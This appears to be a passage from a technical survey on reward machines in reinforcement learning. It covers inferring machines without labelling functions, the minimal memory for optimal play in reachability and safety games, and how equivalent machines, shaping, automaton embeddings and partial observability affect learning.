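The method so far needs someone to write a labelling function. Shehab and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement. The observer sees only the states the agent passes through and the action probabilities after each sequence of states. They call these probabilities the *history policy*. The solver gets extra variables that assign a label to each state, and it searches for the labelling and the graph together. It never needs more labels than there are states.

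The lemma also applies here. If two sequences of states lead to the same state with different action probabilities, their labels must take the machine to different nodes. The depth limit is still |S|·u_max². The true and learned machines may now use different labellings, but each label still depends only on the state, so the triple of state, true node and learned node still determines what can happen next. We can therefore cut cycles as before.

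They tested this on two tasks in 4-by-4 grids. In one, a warehouse robot goes back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. At depth 9, the solver found 12 solutions, all the same up to renaming. Each solution has one label for the pickup point, one for the drop-off point, one for the dangerous cells and one for all other cells. In the patrol task, the solver found 36 solutions, one for each combination of six ways to name the nodes and six ways to name the labels. The observer learns which cells share a label, but not what the labels mean, such as "coffee" or "office".

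The difficulty is the number of histories. There are more state sequences than label sequences, and each negative example is a pair of state sequences. At depth 9, the patrol task already had about 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The solver used a random sample of them.

Most of these pairs rule out only machines that other pairs already rule out, so Shehab and co-authors also let the observer choose which histories to ask about. The observer first solves the problem at a small depth, which leaves many candidate machines. It then looks for two longer sequences of states that lead to the same node in about half of the candidates and to different nodes in the other half, and asks for the agent's action probabilities after each sequence. If the probabilities differ, the query rules out every candidate in which the two sequences lead to the same node, which is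 about half of them. If the probabilities are equal, the query rules out nothing, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

With up to 250 queries at each depth, the results were as follows. "Sample" is the number of candidates used to choose the queries:

| Task | Starting depth | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 3 | 100 | true machine in all 15 trials by depth 12 |
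| Warehouse | 3 | 50 | settled on the true machine by depth 18 |
| Patrol | 6 | 200 | true machine in 96.6% of 30 trials by depth 13 |
| Patrol | 6 | 100 | true machine in 83.3% of 30 trials by depth 13 |

Random queries did much worse. In the warehouse they hadn't produced any useful constraints by depth 20, and in the patrol task they still left 378 candidates on average at depth 13. For the patrol task, the chosen queries reduced the memory for negative examples from 24.76 to 0.147 gigabytes, but they only roughly halved the running time, from about 7,200 seconds to 3,500. About 2,350 of those seconds went on solving the initial problem at depth 6, before the first query.

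Unknown labels also widen the gap in the reward step. One example is the one-node machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is at the office. The agent's behaviour depends only on its current cell, so there are no negative examples, and the solver may give every cell the same label. With one node and one label there is only one reward, and whatever its value, the agent would be indifferent between all actions. The patrol and warehouse tasks avoid this because the labels that matter for the rewards also move the machine between nodes, so the negative examples reveal them. If some labels affect only the rewards, the search would have to test labellings as well as graphs by whether any rewards fit them.

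## Optimal behaviour can need less memory than the minimal automaton

An agent with the coffee machine M can act optimally with two memory states instead of M's three. It has to remember whether it has picked up the coffee, but every action is optimal after the delivery, so the node for the finished errand can share a memory state with either of the other two. Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues (2022), in *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?*, worked out how much memory can be saved in this way when an agent wants to win and doesn't care how long it takes.

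The setting is a game on a graph. Each move from state to state produces a label, and each state belongs to either the agent or an opponent, with the owner picking the move there. A task automaton defines the task. The agent wins a *reachability* task if the automaton ever accepts, and a *safety* task if it never does. The first acceptance decides the outcome, so the accepting node can loop to itself on every label, as u2 does in M₃.

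A *memory structure* is an automaton that reads labels but has no accepting nodes or rewards. The agent follows a policy that chooses each move based on the current state and the memory's current node, without randomising. The memory *suffices* for a task if, on every graph, a single such policy wins from every starting state where winning is possible.

The task automaton always provides enough memory for optimal behaviour. Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues (2020) prove in *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* that playing with a memory is equivalent to playing without one in the product of the graph and the memory. In the product with the task automaton, the agent only has to reach or avoid certain pairs of graph and automaton states, and knowing how it got to the current pair never helps it do that.

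### Histories that share a node must be comparable

The Myhill–Nerode theorem treats two histories as equivalent if exactly the same continuations succeed after both. An agent can often act optimally with less memory than this distinction requires. We write x ≼ y if every infinite continuation that succeeds after x also succeeds after y, and call x and y *comparable* if x ≼ y or y ≼ x. Appending the same labels to both histories preserves the order.

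In the coffee errand, all histories are comparable. Any continuation that completes the errand for an agent without coffee also completes it for an agent already holding coffee, and after a delivery every continuation succeeds. If the task is to avoid a delivery, the order is reversed, but all histories are still comparable.

An agent that can't tell two comparable histories apart can plan for the worse one, because the plan will also work after the better one. If it can't win after the worse one, it can plan for the better one. This fails when the histories are incomparable. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, 2022) gives a small example in which the agent must avoid a run that contains both a and b. The opponent produces one of the two letters, then the agent produces one. The agent must repeat the opponent's letter, which takes two memory nodes.

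The first condition on a memory is therefore that any two histories leading to the same memory node must be comparable. To see why this is necessary, suppose x and y lead to the same node but are incomparable. Then some continuation p wins after x but not after y, and some continuation q wins after y but not after x. In a graph where x and y both lead to a state at which the agent must choose between p and q, the memory is at the same node after either history. The agent therefore makes the same choice in both cases and loses in one of them.

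For safety tasks with a finite automaton, this condition is also sufficient. The automaton nodes that can accompany a given memory node can be ranked from worst to best. In the current state, the agent finds the worst of these nodes from which it could still win, and makes the move that wins from there. The automaton's actual node is at least as good, so the task stays winnable, and a safety task that stays winnable forever is won. For example, an agent that must never deliver a coffee needs no memory. In the corridor, it can go left every time.

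### Progress has to change the memory

In a reachability task, an agent can keep the task winnable for ever without ever winning. The first condition would allow a single memory node for the coffee errand, since all its histories are comparable. But an agent with one node makes the same choice every time it is in the hall, so it either fetches coffee repeatedly or never fetches any.

The second condition rules this out. Suppose a history x leads the memory to a node m, and a label sequence w takes the memory from m back to m. If w also makes progress, meaning that xw is strictly better than x, then x followed by w repeated forever must win.

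This is necessary for a similar reason. Since xw is strictly better than x, some continuation z wins after xw but not after x. In a graph where x leads to a state with a loop labelled w and an exit labelled z, the agent could win by going round the loop once and then leaving. But its memory is at m each time it chooses, so it makes the same choice every time. It either leaves at once and loses, or goes round for ever, which also loses unless repeating w wins.

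Bouyer and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are sufficient for reachability tasks. The agent again plans for the worst automaton node from which it can still win, and now takes the quickest guaranteed win from that node. As long as the assumed node changes only by following the labels, the time left until the win keeps shrinking. The agent can also fall back to assuming a worse node. If it did so infinitely often, some label sequence would make progress and return the memory to the same node, yet fail to win when repeated. The second condition rules this out.

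Safety tasks always meet the second condition. If w makes progress once, each further w leaves the agent at least as well off as before, so an agent that keeps repeating w never loses.

If randomising were allowed, an agent without memory could go left or right in the corridor with equal probability, and it would eventually deliver the coffee with probability 1. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes a similar game, in which a player who must keep visiting two places can replace the one bit of memory with a coin toss. Randomising takes longer than using memory, though, so it lowers the discounted return.

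### Five letters, six nodes, two memories

Suppose the only labels are a and b, and the agent must produce a, b, a, b, a in that order, with any other letters allowed in between. The minimal automaton counts how many of the five letters the agent has completed, so it has six nodes, 0 to 5. Bouyer and colleagues show that remembering only the last letter is enough. (The memory starts as if the last letter had been b.)

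The six nodes form a line, so the first condition holds. For the second, suppose the last letter was b. The automaton is then at node 0, 2 or 4, or has already accepted. A label sequence that makes progress from one of these nodes must contain an a, and if it also returns the memory to "last letter b", it must end in b. Repeating it forever therefore produces infinitely many a's and b's, which wins. The same argument works with the letters swapped. One memory node is not enough, because a single a makes progress from node 0 but repeating it doesn't win.

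When both letters are always within reach, the policy is to go for the letter that didn't come last. The same argument applies to longer patrols. A patrol of 101 alternating letters has a minimal automaton with 102 nodes, but the agent still needs only two.

The agent can't determine from this memory when the task is done, since "last letter a" corresponds to nodes 1, 3 and 5. As with the smaller stack-avoid machine, checking whether the run has succeeded requires a separate record.

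### Three nodes, or two if the memory knows the graph

In another example of Bouyer and colleagues, the labels are a, b, c and d, and the agent must avoid seeing both a and b and, after that, both c and d. The order within each pair doesn't matter. The minimal automaton has seven nodes, which we can call start, a, b, ab, abc, abd and lost. Only two pairs are incomparable, namely a with b, and abc with abd. This memory has three nodes:

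| Memory node | What it records | Possible automaton nodes |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | no b so far | start, a |
| m2 | b has occurred, and the latest c or d since then, if any, was d | b, ab, abd, lost |
| m3 | b has occurred, and the latest c or d since then was c | b, ab, abc, lost |

No row contains an incomparable pair, so the memory suffices.

Two memory nodes are not enough. The histories a and b are incomparable, so they would have to lead to different nodes, say m and m′. The history "a, c" leaves the automaton at node a, which is still incomparable with b, so it must lead to m as well. Hence c loops at m. By the same reasoning, c and d both loop at both nodes. But then "a, b, c" and "a, b, d" lead to the same memory node, which is a contradiction because they are incomparable.

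The argument relies on the memory reading only labels. If the memory can also read which move the agent or the opponent made, we can tailor it to one graph and let the same memory node stand for different automaton nodes in different states, so two nodes are enough. Colcombet and colleagues prove that, for a safety task with a finite automaton, the number of tailored memory nodes needed in the worst graph is exactly the size of the largest set of pairwise incomparable histories, excluding histories after which the agent has already lost.

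That number can still be large. Suppose an agent must leave at least one of k rooms unvisited. The automaton records the set of rooms visited, so it has 2ᵏ nodes. Two histories are incomparable if each includes a room that the other lacks. The largest family of mutually incomparable sets consists of all sets with half the rooms, so ten rooms give 252 memory nodes instead of 1,024.

In a generalised reachability game, one player tries to visit all the targets and the other tries to prevent it. *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) shows that 2ᵏ memory nodes suffice for either player when there are k targets, and that the avoiding player can merge some of these nodes. The bound from incomparable histories does not depend on the size of the targets, and is 10 nodes for five targets and 20 for six. *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games with Target Sets* (2026) presents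 games with targets of size two in which the avoiding player needs five nodes for five targets and six nodes for six targets.

### Checking a memory is easy, finding the smallest is hard

Checking a given memory against both conditions takes polynomial time. The first condition requires any two automaton nodes that can occur with the same memory node to be comparable, and running the memory alongside the task automaton finds these nodes. For the second, Bouyer and colleagues show that it's enough to look for a label sequence that loops at a memory node, takes the automaton from a node q₁ to a better, non-accepting node q₂, and then loops at q₂. A search over triples of nodes finds such a sequence if there is one.

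Finding the smallest memory is NP-complete for both kinds of task, whereas minimising the automaton takes time of order n log n. The difficulty is similar to that for machines with blanks in their tables. Comparability isn't transitive, since in the seven-node example a and b are each comparable with the start but not with each other. We therefore have to cover the nodes with closed groups of comparable nodes, and these groups may overlap.

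Bouyer and colleagues prove hardness by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip that visits every vertex of a directed graph exactly once. They combine the given graph with a plain ring of the same size in one automaton. If the vertices can be divided into the smallest conceivable number of groups, each ring vertex must share a group with one graph vertex, and neighbours on the ring must be paired with neighbours in the graph. Listing these partners in ring order gives the round trip. For practical use, they supply a program that finds a smallest memory with a satisfiability solver.

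For a long time, it was unclear whether any algorithm could compute the number of nodes needed with tailored memory, even for reachability tasks. In *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*, Casares and Ohlmann (2025) show that an algorithm exists for every task that a finite automaton can define on infinite sequences, and that the problem is in NP for both kinds of memory. They leave open whether it can be solved in polynomial time for tailored memory.

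### Opponents add nothing here

Both necessity proofs work with finite graphs in which the agent makes every choice. The two histories x and y can begin in different starting states. So if a memory suffices on finite graphs without an opponent, it also suffices on infinite graphs and against any opponent.

This is specific to regular reachability and safety tasks. In an example from Casares and Ohlmann, an agent that must produce at least two of n different labels infinitely often needs two memory nodes when it acts alone, but n when it faces an opponent.

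The result depends on requiring one policy that wins from every possible start. Suppose an agent wins if its first label is a, or if its first two labels are b, b. From each starting state where the agent can win, some policy without memory wins, but a single policy for all of them can need two nodes. In the same state, the agent may need to get a if the run begins there, but b if it arrives there with its first b. An agent with a random starting state needs a single policy.

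### What changes with chance and discounting

The theorem is about winning for certain, whereas an agent with a reward machine maximises its expected discounted return in an environment with chance. Both differences matter. For example, a reward machine that gives 1 when the agent completes a, b, a, b, a and 0 otherwise has the same nodes as the six-node automaton.

Chance alone can make the two-node memory insufficient. Suppose the agent reaches a hall after either "a, b, a, b" or "b, b, b, b", so the last letter is b in both cases. The left door leads to a room that produces only a's. The right door leads, with probability one half, to a room where a and b alternate for ever, and otherwise to a room that produces only b's. An agent that needs one more letter should go left, where it is certain to succeed. An agent that needs all five should go right, because it has no chance on the left.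 The theorem doesn't cover the second agent, since it can't be certain of winning.

Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* that chance can increase the memory needed for optimal behaviour. They give an example of a task that requires memory only when chance is involved.

Discounting has the same effect even if nothing random happens after the hall. Let the near door produce letters at once but change them only every third step: a, a, a, b, b, b, a and so on. The far door first wastes three steps and then alternates quickly: b, b, b, a, b, a, b, a. Both doors always lead to success, so for an agent that only wants to win, the choice doesn't matter. Counting from the hall with γ = 0.9, the returns are:

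| Letters still needed | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 |

If the two histories are equally likely, an agent that counts its remaining letters gets about 0.74 on average. An agent that remembers only the last letter must pick the same door after both histories, so it gets at most 0.64. The loss shrinks as γ approaches 1, to about 0.015 at γ = 0.99.

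No other two-node memory would do better in every environment. In fact, the agent needs five nodes, one for each number of letters still missing. The finished task needs no node of its own. For any two unfinished histories, one closer to completion than the other, an environment can offer two doors. The first produces exactly the letters the closer history still needs and then repeats the last of them for ever. The second wastes a step and then alternates for ever. The agent should take the first door after the closer history and the second door after the other.

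### The smallest memory for discounted reward

For general payoffs in environments with chance, Bouyer, Oualhadj and co-authors require that when two histories share a memory node, no future is better than another after one history and worse after the other. If G₁ and G₂ are the discounted returns still to come after the two histories, the earlier result on scaling and shaping shows that this holds exactly when G₁ = cG₂ + k for some c > 0, or when one of the two returns is constant. Otherwise, there is an environment with a single decision where the optimal choices after the two histories are opposite.

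This condition is also sufficient. If it holds at every memory node, the agent can always take an action that is optimal for the reward machine's true node, and doing so at every step is optimal when γ < 1. A separate condition about progress is unnecessary because delaying a reward already lowers the return.

The smallest memory is then easy to find, so the hardness result for winning does not apply here. Among nodes whose later returns are not constant, the relation "never disagree" is transitive, so these nodes fall into classes and the agent needs one memory node per class. Nodes with constant later returns can share any memory node. To find the classes, we can rescale each node's later returns to run from 0 for the worst label sequence to 1 for the best, then apply Moore's algorithm to the rescaled machine.

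A soft-optimal agent needs more memory. Its action probabilities depend on the size of the differences in return, so c must be 1, and it acts at random once nothing is at stake, so it has to remember that too. It needs one memory node for each node of the normal form under shaping. The requirements for three tasks are:

| Task | Minimal automaton | To win for certain | For the best discounted return | For the soft-optimal policy |
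|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Never coffee, then office (−1 for the first delivery) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a, b, a, b, a | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Counting nodes can exaggerate such differences. Randour describes a player who must go round a loop N times before moving on, which takes N + 1 memory nodes but only one counter in a program. The five nodes for a, b, a, b, a also form a counter. With discounting, the patrol of 101 letters needs 101 memory nodes instead of two, but a programmer would store them as a single number.

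## How equivalent machines differ for a learning agent

Most agents have to learn by trial and error, and the number of steps this takes can differ greatly between two machines with the same optimal policies. A redundant node or a shaped reward makes no difference, however, to an agent that can calculate its optimal policy in advance.

### One value table per node

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every step. On the product of environment and machine, this amounts to one table q_u for each node u. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, while the machine gives the reward r and moves from u to u′. The agent then moves q_u(s, a) part of the way, by a fraction α called the learning rate, towards

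r + γ · max over a′ of q_u′(s′, a′).

This corrects only the table of the node the machine was in. But the agent knows the machine, so it can work out what the same step would have earned from any other node and where the machine would have gone next. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in *Q-learning for reward machines* (QRM), which updates the tables of all nodes after every step. The environment's move from s to s′ doesn't depend on the node, so the imagined steps have the right probabilities. Like ordinary Q-learning, QRM therefore converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action everywhere.

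In the corridor with M, let all estimates start at 0 and let α = 1. The agent first walks into the office without coffee, then fetches coffee and brings it to the office, so the labels are o, n, c, n, o. Ordinary Q-learning learns nothing useful from the first step, which earned 0. QRM also updates the table for u1, where the same step would have earned 1, so it has already learned the value of entering the office with coffee. On the first step of the second episode, QRM gives fetching coffee its correct value of 0.81. Ordinary Q-learning, following the same route, reaches this value one episode later.

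CRM (for "counterfactual experiences"), a later version of QRM, does exactly the same thing as QRM when both use tables. They differ with neural networks, because QRM trains one network per node, while CRM trains a single network that takes the node as an input.

### The price of a duplicate node

M₄, the clumsy reward machine for the coffee task, has two nodes for "coffee held", u1a and u1b, and switches between them whenever the label is n. If M₄ has the same rewards as M, an agent using ordinary Q-learning has nine reachable pairs to learn about instead of seven. On the direct route, the agent always passes the hall in u1b, so the extra pairs don't add to what it has to learn. But if it turns back to the coffee machine, it next enters the hall in u1a and has to learn again that the office is on the right.

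With shared updates the duplicate costs no extra steps at all. Suppose the tables of u1a and u1b start out equal. Any step gives both the same reward and sends them to nodes that are again equivalent, whose tables are equal too, so both tables receive the same correction and stay equal. The agent therefore learns exactly as it would with M, given the same random choices. (If an action can leave the agent where it was, the program should calculate all the corrections before it writes any of them down.)

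Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, show the same contrast with bounds on *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. For an environment with O states and A actions, a machine with Q nodes, and T steps in total divided into episodes of H steps, a learner that treats the product as an arbitrary environment has worst-case regret of at least order √(HQOAT). Their algorithm estimates only the environment's transition probabilities and takes the rest from the known machine. Once T is large enough, its regret is about √(HOAT), with Q appearing only inside a logarithm. Splitting every node into four copies therefore doubles the first bound but barely changes the second.

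This requires the agent to know the machine. If the machine's transitions are random and the agent must also estimate their probabilities, the number of nodes matters again, and the bounds in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* have a separate term for it.

Shared updates still take computing time, since the agent makes one correction per node at every step. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' single-task experiments, CRM took 11.9 seconds on the office grid, compared with 2.5 for ordinary Q-learning, and 6.3 minutes on a Minecraft-like grid, compared with 0.9. A duplicate node adds to the computing time. With a single neural network, the argument that duplicates stay equal also no longer holds, because the network receives different inputs for u1a and u1b and has to learn that they are equivalent.

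A redundant node can even help. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical method, HRM, which treats each arrow between nodes as a subtask. It learns to complete every subtask as fast as possible and learns separately which one to attempt next. HRM often settles on a suboptimal policy because the subtask "get coffee" leads the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even if that machine is far from the office.

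Suppose two coffee machines have different labels. One is a single step from the agent but five steps from the office, and the other is two steps from the agent and right next to the office. The minimal reward machine has one node for "coffee held", which gives HRM only one subtask for getting coffee, so it goes to the nearer coffee machine and gets a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A reward-equivalent machine with a separate node for coffee from each source gives HRM two subtasks to choose between, so it can learn to use the farther coffee machine and get a return of 0.81.

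### Carrying tables over to a new machine

JIRP has a further problem because it infers the reward machine while it learns. Each time a new hypothesis replaces the old one, the nodes change and the old tables no longer match any of them. The basic version of JIRP then reinitializes every table.

Xu and colleagues improve on this by comparing every node of the new machine with every node of the old one. If two nodes are equivalent, their optimal values are equal, so the new node receives the old node's table. They also wait a fixed number of episodes (100 for the car, 30 for the grids) before inferring a new machine, so that they can handle several contradictions at once. Neither change affects the guarantee of convergence.

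Suppose JIRP's hypothesis is N, and JIRP switches to M after the agent finds that the office earns nothing without coffee. N's initial node v0 gives 1 for the next o and nothing afterwards, as does M's node u1. JIRP therefore copies v0's table to u1 and the table of N's finished node to u2, so only u0 starts without learned values. The agent keeps what it learned about getting to the office and only has to learn about getting coffee.

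The inherited table may contain mistakes. JIRP uses the observed reward for its presumed current node, so every visit to the office without coffee has lowered v0's estimates. These mistakes do no lasting harm because Q-learning converges from any starting values.

A bigger limitation is that two nodes are equivalent only if their futures match. If the new machine differs from the old one only in its last stage, every node that can still reach that stage has a different future, and JIRP discards the node's table even if the values have hardly changed. Corrections to the beginning of a task, as in the example, preserve much more. It is hard to say how much the copying helps in practice, because Xu and colleagues compared JIRP with other methods with all its improvements switched on.

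Other algorithms, such as Prob-IRM from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, restart the policy whenever they learn a new machine. In Prob-IRM's tests on the coffee errand, learning a reward machine once was enough, so restarting lost little.

### Shaped rewards and learning speed

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies alone, but designers use it because it can make them easier to find. For Q-learning with tables, we can say exactly what it does. Let q be the tables without shaping and q′ the tables with it, and suppose that at the start

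q_u(s, a) = q′_u(s, a) + Φ(u).

After a step from u to u′, the shaped tables move towards

r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) + γ · max q′_u′(s′, a′) = [r + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′)] − Φ(u).

The unshaped tables move towards the value in the bracket, so the difference between the two sets of tables remains Φ(u). This difference is the same for every action, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves, behaves identically in both cases. Shaping is therefore equivalent to choosing different starting values for the tables.

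Using the earlier potential of 0.5 for holding coffee, with tables that start at 0, is equivalent to starting u1's table at 0.5. With α = 1, the first pickup raises the value of going left from the hall to 0.45, so the agent prefers to fetch coffee even though it has not yet delivered any.

The potentials that Toro Icarte and colleagues used for the errand with decorations, −0.9 without coffee and −1 with it, add no reward for picking up the coffee, but they do lower the agent's starting estimates. In the grid experiments, all estimates started at 2, well above anything the agent could earn. Starting values that are too high make an agent explore, because each action it tries returns less than estimated and it moves on to another. Shaping with these potentials is equivalent to starting at 1.1 without coffee and at 1 with it, which is still high enough to encourage exploration but takes fewer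 tries to correct. If the estimates had started at 0, the same potentials would have been equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1, and the agent would have tended to stick with whatever it tried first.

In the experiments, shaping sped up both ordinary Q-learning and CRM on the office and Minecraft grids. It made HRM worse, and Toro Icarte and colleagues aren't certain why. The cause may be that HRM's subtasks end when the node changes, so the shaping terms don't cancel within a subtask. A subtask that reaches the coffee in k steps gets a bonus of 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, and shaping leaves a penalty of 0.9ᵏ. The sum is 0.1 · 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, so only a tenth of the incentive to be quick remains.

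Shaping didn't help in continuous environments, where neural networks replace the tables. In a world of moving coloured balls, with one policy for ten tasks, it made every method worse. This may be partly because a network can't start with a different value for each node and has to learn the offsets from data.

A more recent test, in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, was more favourable. The event detectors make mistakes, so the agent has only a probability for each node, and Prob-IRM averages the nodes' potentials, weighted by those probabilities. Nodes fewer arrows away from the accepting node have higher potentials. On the coffee errand, shaping made learning faster and the final returns slightly higher. However, the episode ends at the accepting node, which has the highest potential, while a failure node has a very low one. By the rule about endings,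 this shaping isn't neutral. It widens the gap between success and failure, so it can change how much risk an agent should take to save time.

Some methods adjust the rewards during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these from methods that assign fixed potentials to an automaton's nodes. Fixed potentials are ordinary potential-based shaping on the product of the environment and the automaton, so they are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. A method that rewrites the reward function whenever the agent's success rate is too low replaces the reward, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

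### Policies that read the automaton

So far, each agent has learned one task or a fixed set of tasks. A single policy can also be trained to take a task automaton as input and carry out whatever task it describes. The policy is a neural network, so an encoder first has to turn the automaton into a vector. Ideally, redundant structure in the automaton would not affect the vector, since otherwise the policy has to learn the same task separately for each equivalent automaton.

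Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train an encoder to give two automata the same vector exactly when they are bisimilar. Their automata have accepting nodes, rejecting nodes and undecided ones. A label earns 1 if it leaves the automaton in an accepting node, −1 if it leaves it in a rejecting node, and 0 otherwise. Write A·a for what remains of task A after the label a. The distance between two tasks is then the solution of

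d(A, B) = max over labels a of [ |R(A, a) − R(B, a)| + γ · d(A·a, B·a) ],

where R is the reward. The distance is the largest discounted difference in rewards that any label sequence can produce, and it is 0 exactly when the automata are bisimilar.

M₃ and M₄ are at distance 0. For M₃ and N₂ with γ = 0.9, the label c leads to no difference in reward, because once the agent has coffee, the rest of the errand is N₂. The label o makes the rewards differ because it completes N₂, which gives a reward of 1 per step from that step on, while M₃ gives 0 as long as no coffee appears. The distance is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

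Computing this for all pairs of automata would take far too long, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues train a graph neural network to produce vectors whose distances satisfy the equation. They scale each vector to length 1 before measuring distances. A second network learns to pick the labels that best expose the difference between two automata. By the theorem, if training reaches the maximum of its objective, two automata get the same vector if and only if they are bisimilar. A policy given only the vectors can then do as well as one given the automata, in any environment and with any labelling.

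The theorem assumes that accepting and rejecting nodes are final, so it doesn't cover a task such as "be at the office now", which can succeed and then stop succeeding. It also assumes that the number of nodes is bounded, that the encoder is large enough to give different automata different vectors, and that training succeeds completely. Yalcinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that their training algorithm doesn't guarantee complete success.

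The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that distances between the vectors can solve the equation. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. But the rewards defined for a completed task and a failed one differ by 2 at every step, so the equation requires a distance of 2/(1 − γ), or 20 at γ = 0.9. An encoder may still keep all tasks apart without getting the distances right, but the theorem as stated doesn't establish that it will.

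The experiment trained the encoder on automata with up to 10 nodes and also tested it on automata with 11 to 20. No two different tasks among the sampled automata received the same vector, to an accuracy of 10⁻⁸. Policies for tasks with three to six nodes also learned better with these vectors than with vectors from an earlier method that had no such guarantee. All results are over five random seeds. The collision test is lenient, because two vectors a millionth apart would pass it and still have nearly the same effect on a policy.

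The encoder ignores differences that don't matter in any environment, but it can't ignore a difference just because it doesn't matter in the current one. In the rearranged corridor, where the agent must pass the coffee machine to reach the office, M and N always give the same rewards, but their automata still get different vectors. They should if the policy may later be used in another building, but in this one the policy has to learn to behave the same way for both vectors.

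### Nodes as memory of what the agent cannot see

All the results about reward-equivalent machines assumed that the agent sees the full state of the environment. If the agent sees only part of the state, the machine's nodes can also record what the agent observed earlier. Two machines that give identical rewards can then differ greatly in how useful they are to the agent.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a building that has three rooms off a hallway. A button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in the red or the blue room. Eating it earns 1, and the agent can then press the button again. The agent sees only the room it is in. Three machines give the same rewards:

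| Nodes | What the nodes record | What the agent can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | cannot tell in the hallway whether it has pressed the button or where it has looked |
| 3 | press the button; try the blue room; try the red room | act optimally |
| 4 | no cookie; red or blue; red; blue | act optimally and predict what it will see |

Minimising either of the larger machines gives the single-node machine, because the reward depends only on whether the agent has just eaten a cookie. Even if an agent without memory knew that it had pressed the button, it could only pick one of the two rooms at random each time, so it would need two visits on average to find the cookie. An agent that remembers where it has looked needs one and a half visits on average.

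This is consistent with the theorem that equal rewards mean equal optimal policies. An agent that remembers its whole history has the same optimal policies under all three machines. The difference appears when the agent can use only what it currently sees and the current node to choose its actions.

We therefore need another standard for judging machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine *perfect* if the current observation, node and action predict the next observation and reward just as well as the entire history does. Optimal policies for a perfect machine are optimal for the original problem. The machine with three nodes shows that this condition is stricter than necessary. But Toro Icarte and colleagues thought that searching directly for machines that support optimal behaviour would take too much computation, because it requires working out the best policy for every candidate.

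Their algorithm instead looks for a machine whose node and current label leave the fewest possibilities for the next label, which takes less computation. Given unlimited data, every perfect machine achieves this minimum, but imperfect machines may achieve it too. In one counterexample, a button switches off a force that usually drags the agent downwards. Pressing it changes how likely each movement is without making any label possible or impossible, so a machine can achieve the minimum without recording whether the button was pressed.

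The method did far better on the cookie problem and two similar problems than four deep learning algorithms of the time, three of which used recurrent networks as memory. It came close to the optimum on the cookie problem and one of the others. The deep learning algorithms made little progress on any of the three problems, even though the comparison used their best runs and the median of the method's runs.

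Partial observability also makes shared updates less reliable. If the agent enters the red room and finds a cookie, using this step to update the node for "the cookie is in the blue room" would train that node on something that can't happen there. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore update a node only if, according to the data, the observed label can occur there. This removes impossible steps but doesn't correct for steps that are more likely at one node than at another, as with the button and the force. Even so, the version with one network per node and shared updates learned faster than a single network without them. It also found a much better policy in a problem with two keys and two locked doors, though its progress was less stable.

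When event detectors are unreliable, the agent can't be sure which node the machine is in, and even arrows that it should never use can matter. The handwritten coffee machine in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* goes straight from its first node to the accepting node if coffee and office are detected together. The two never truly occur together in the building, but each false detection adds a little to the probability that the errand is finished. Prob-IRM ends an episode once the final nodes have a combined probability of one half. With noise in all the relevant detectors, the probability wrongly given to the final nodes grew more slowly in the machine that Prob-IRM had learned than in the handwritten one, and agents using the learned machine did better.
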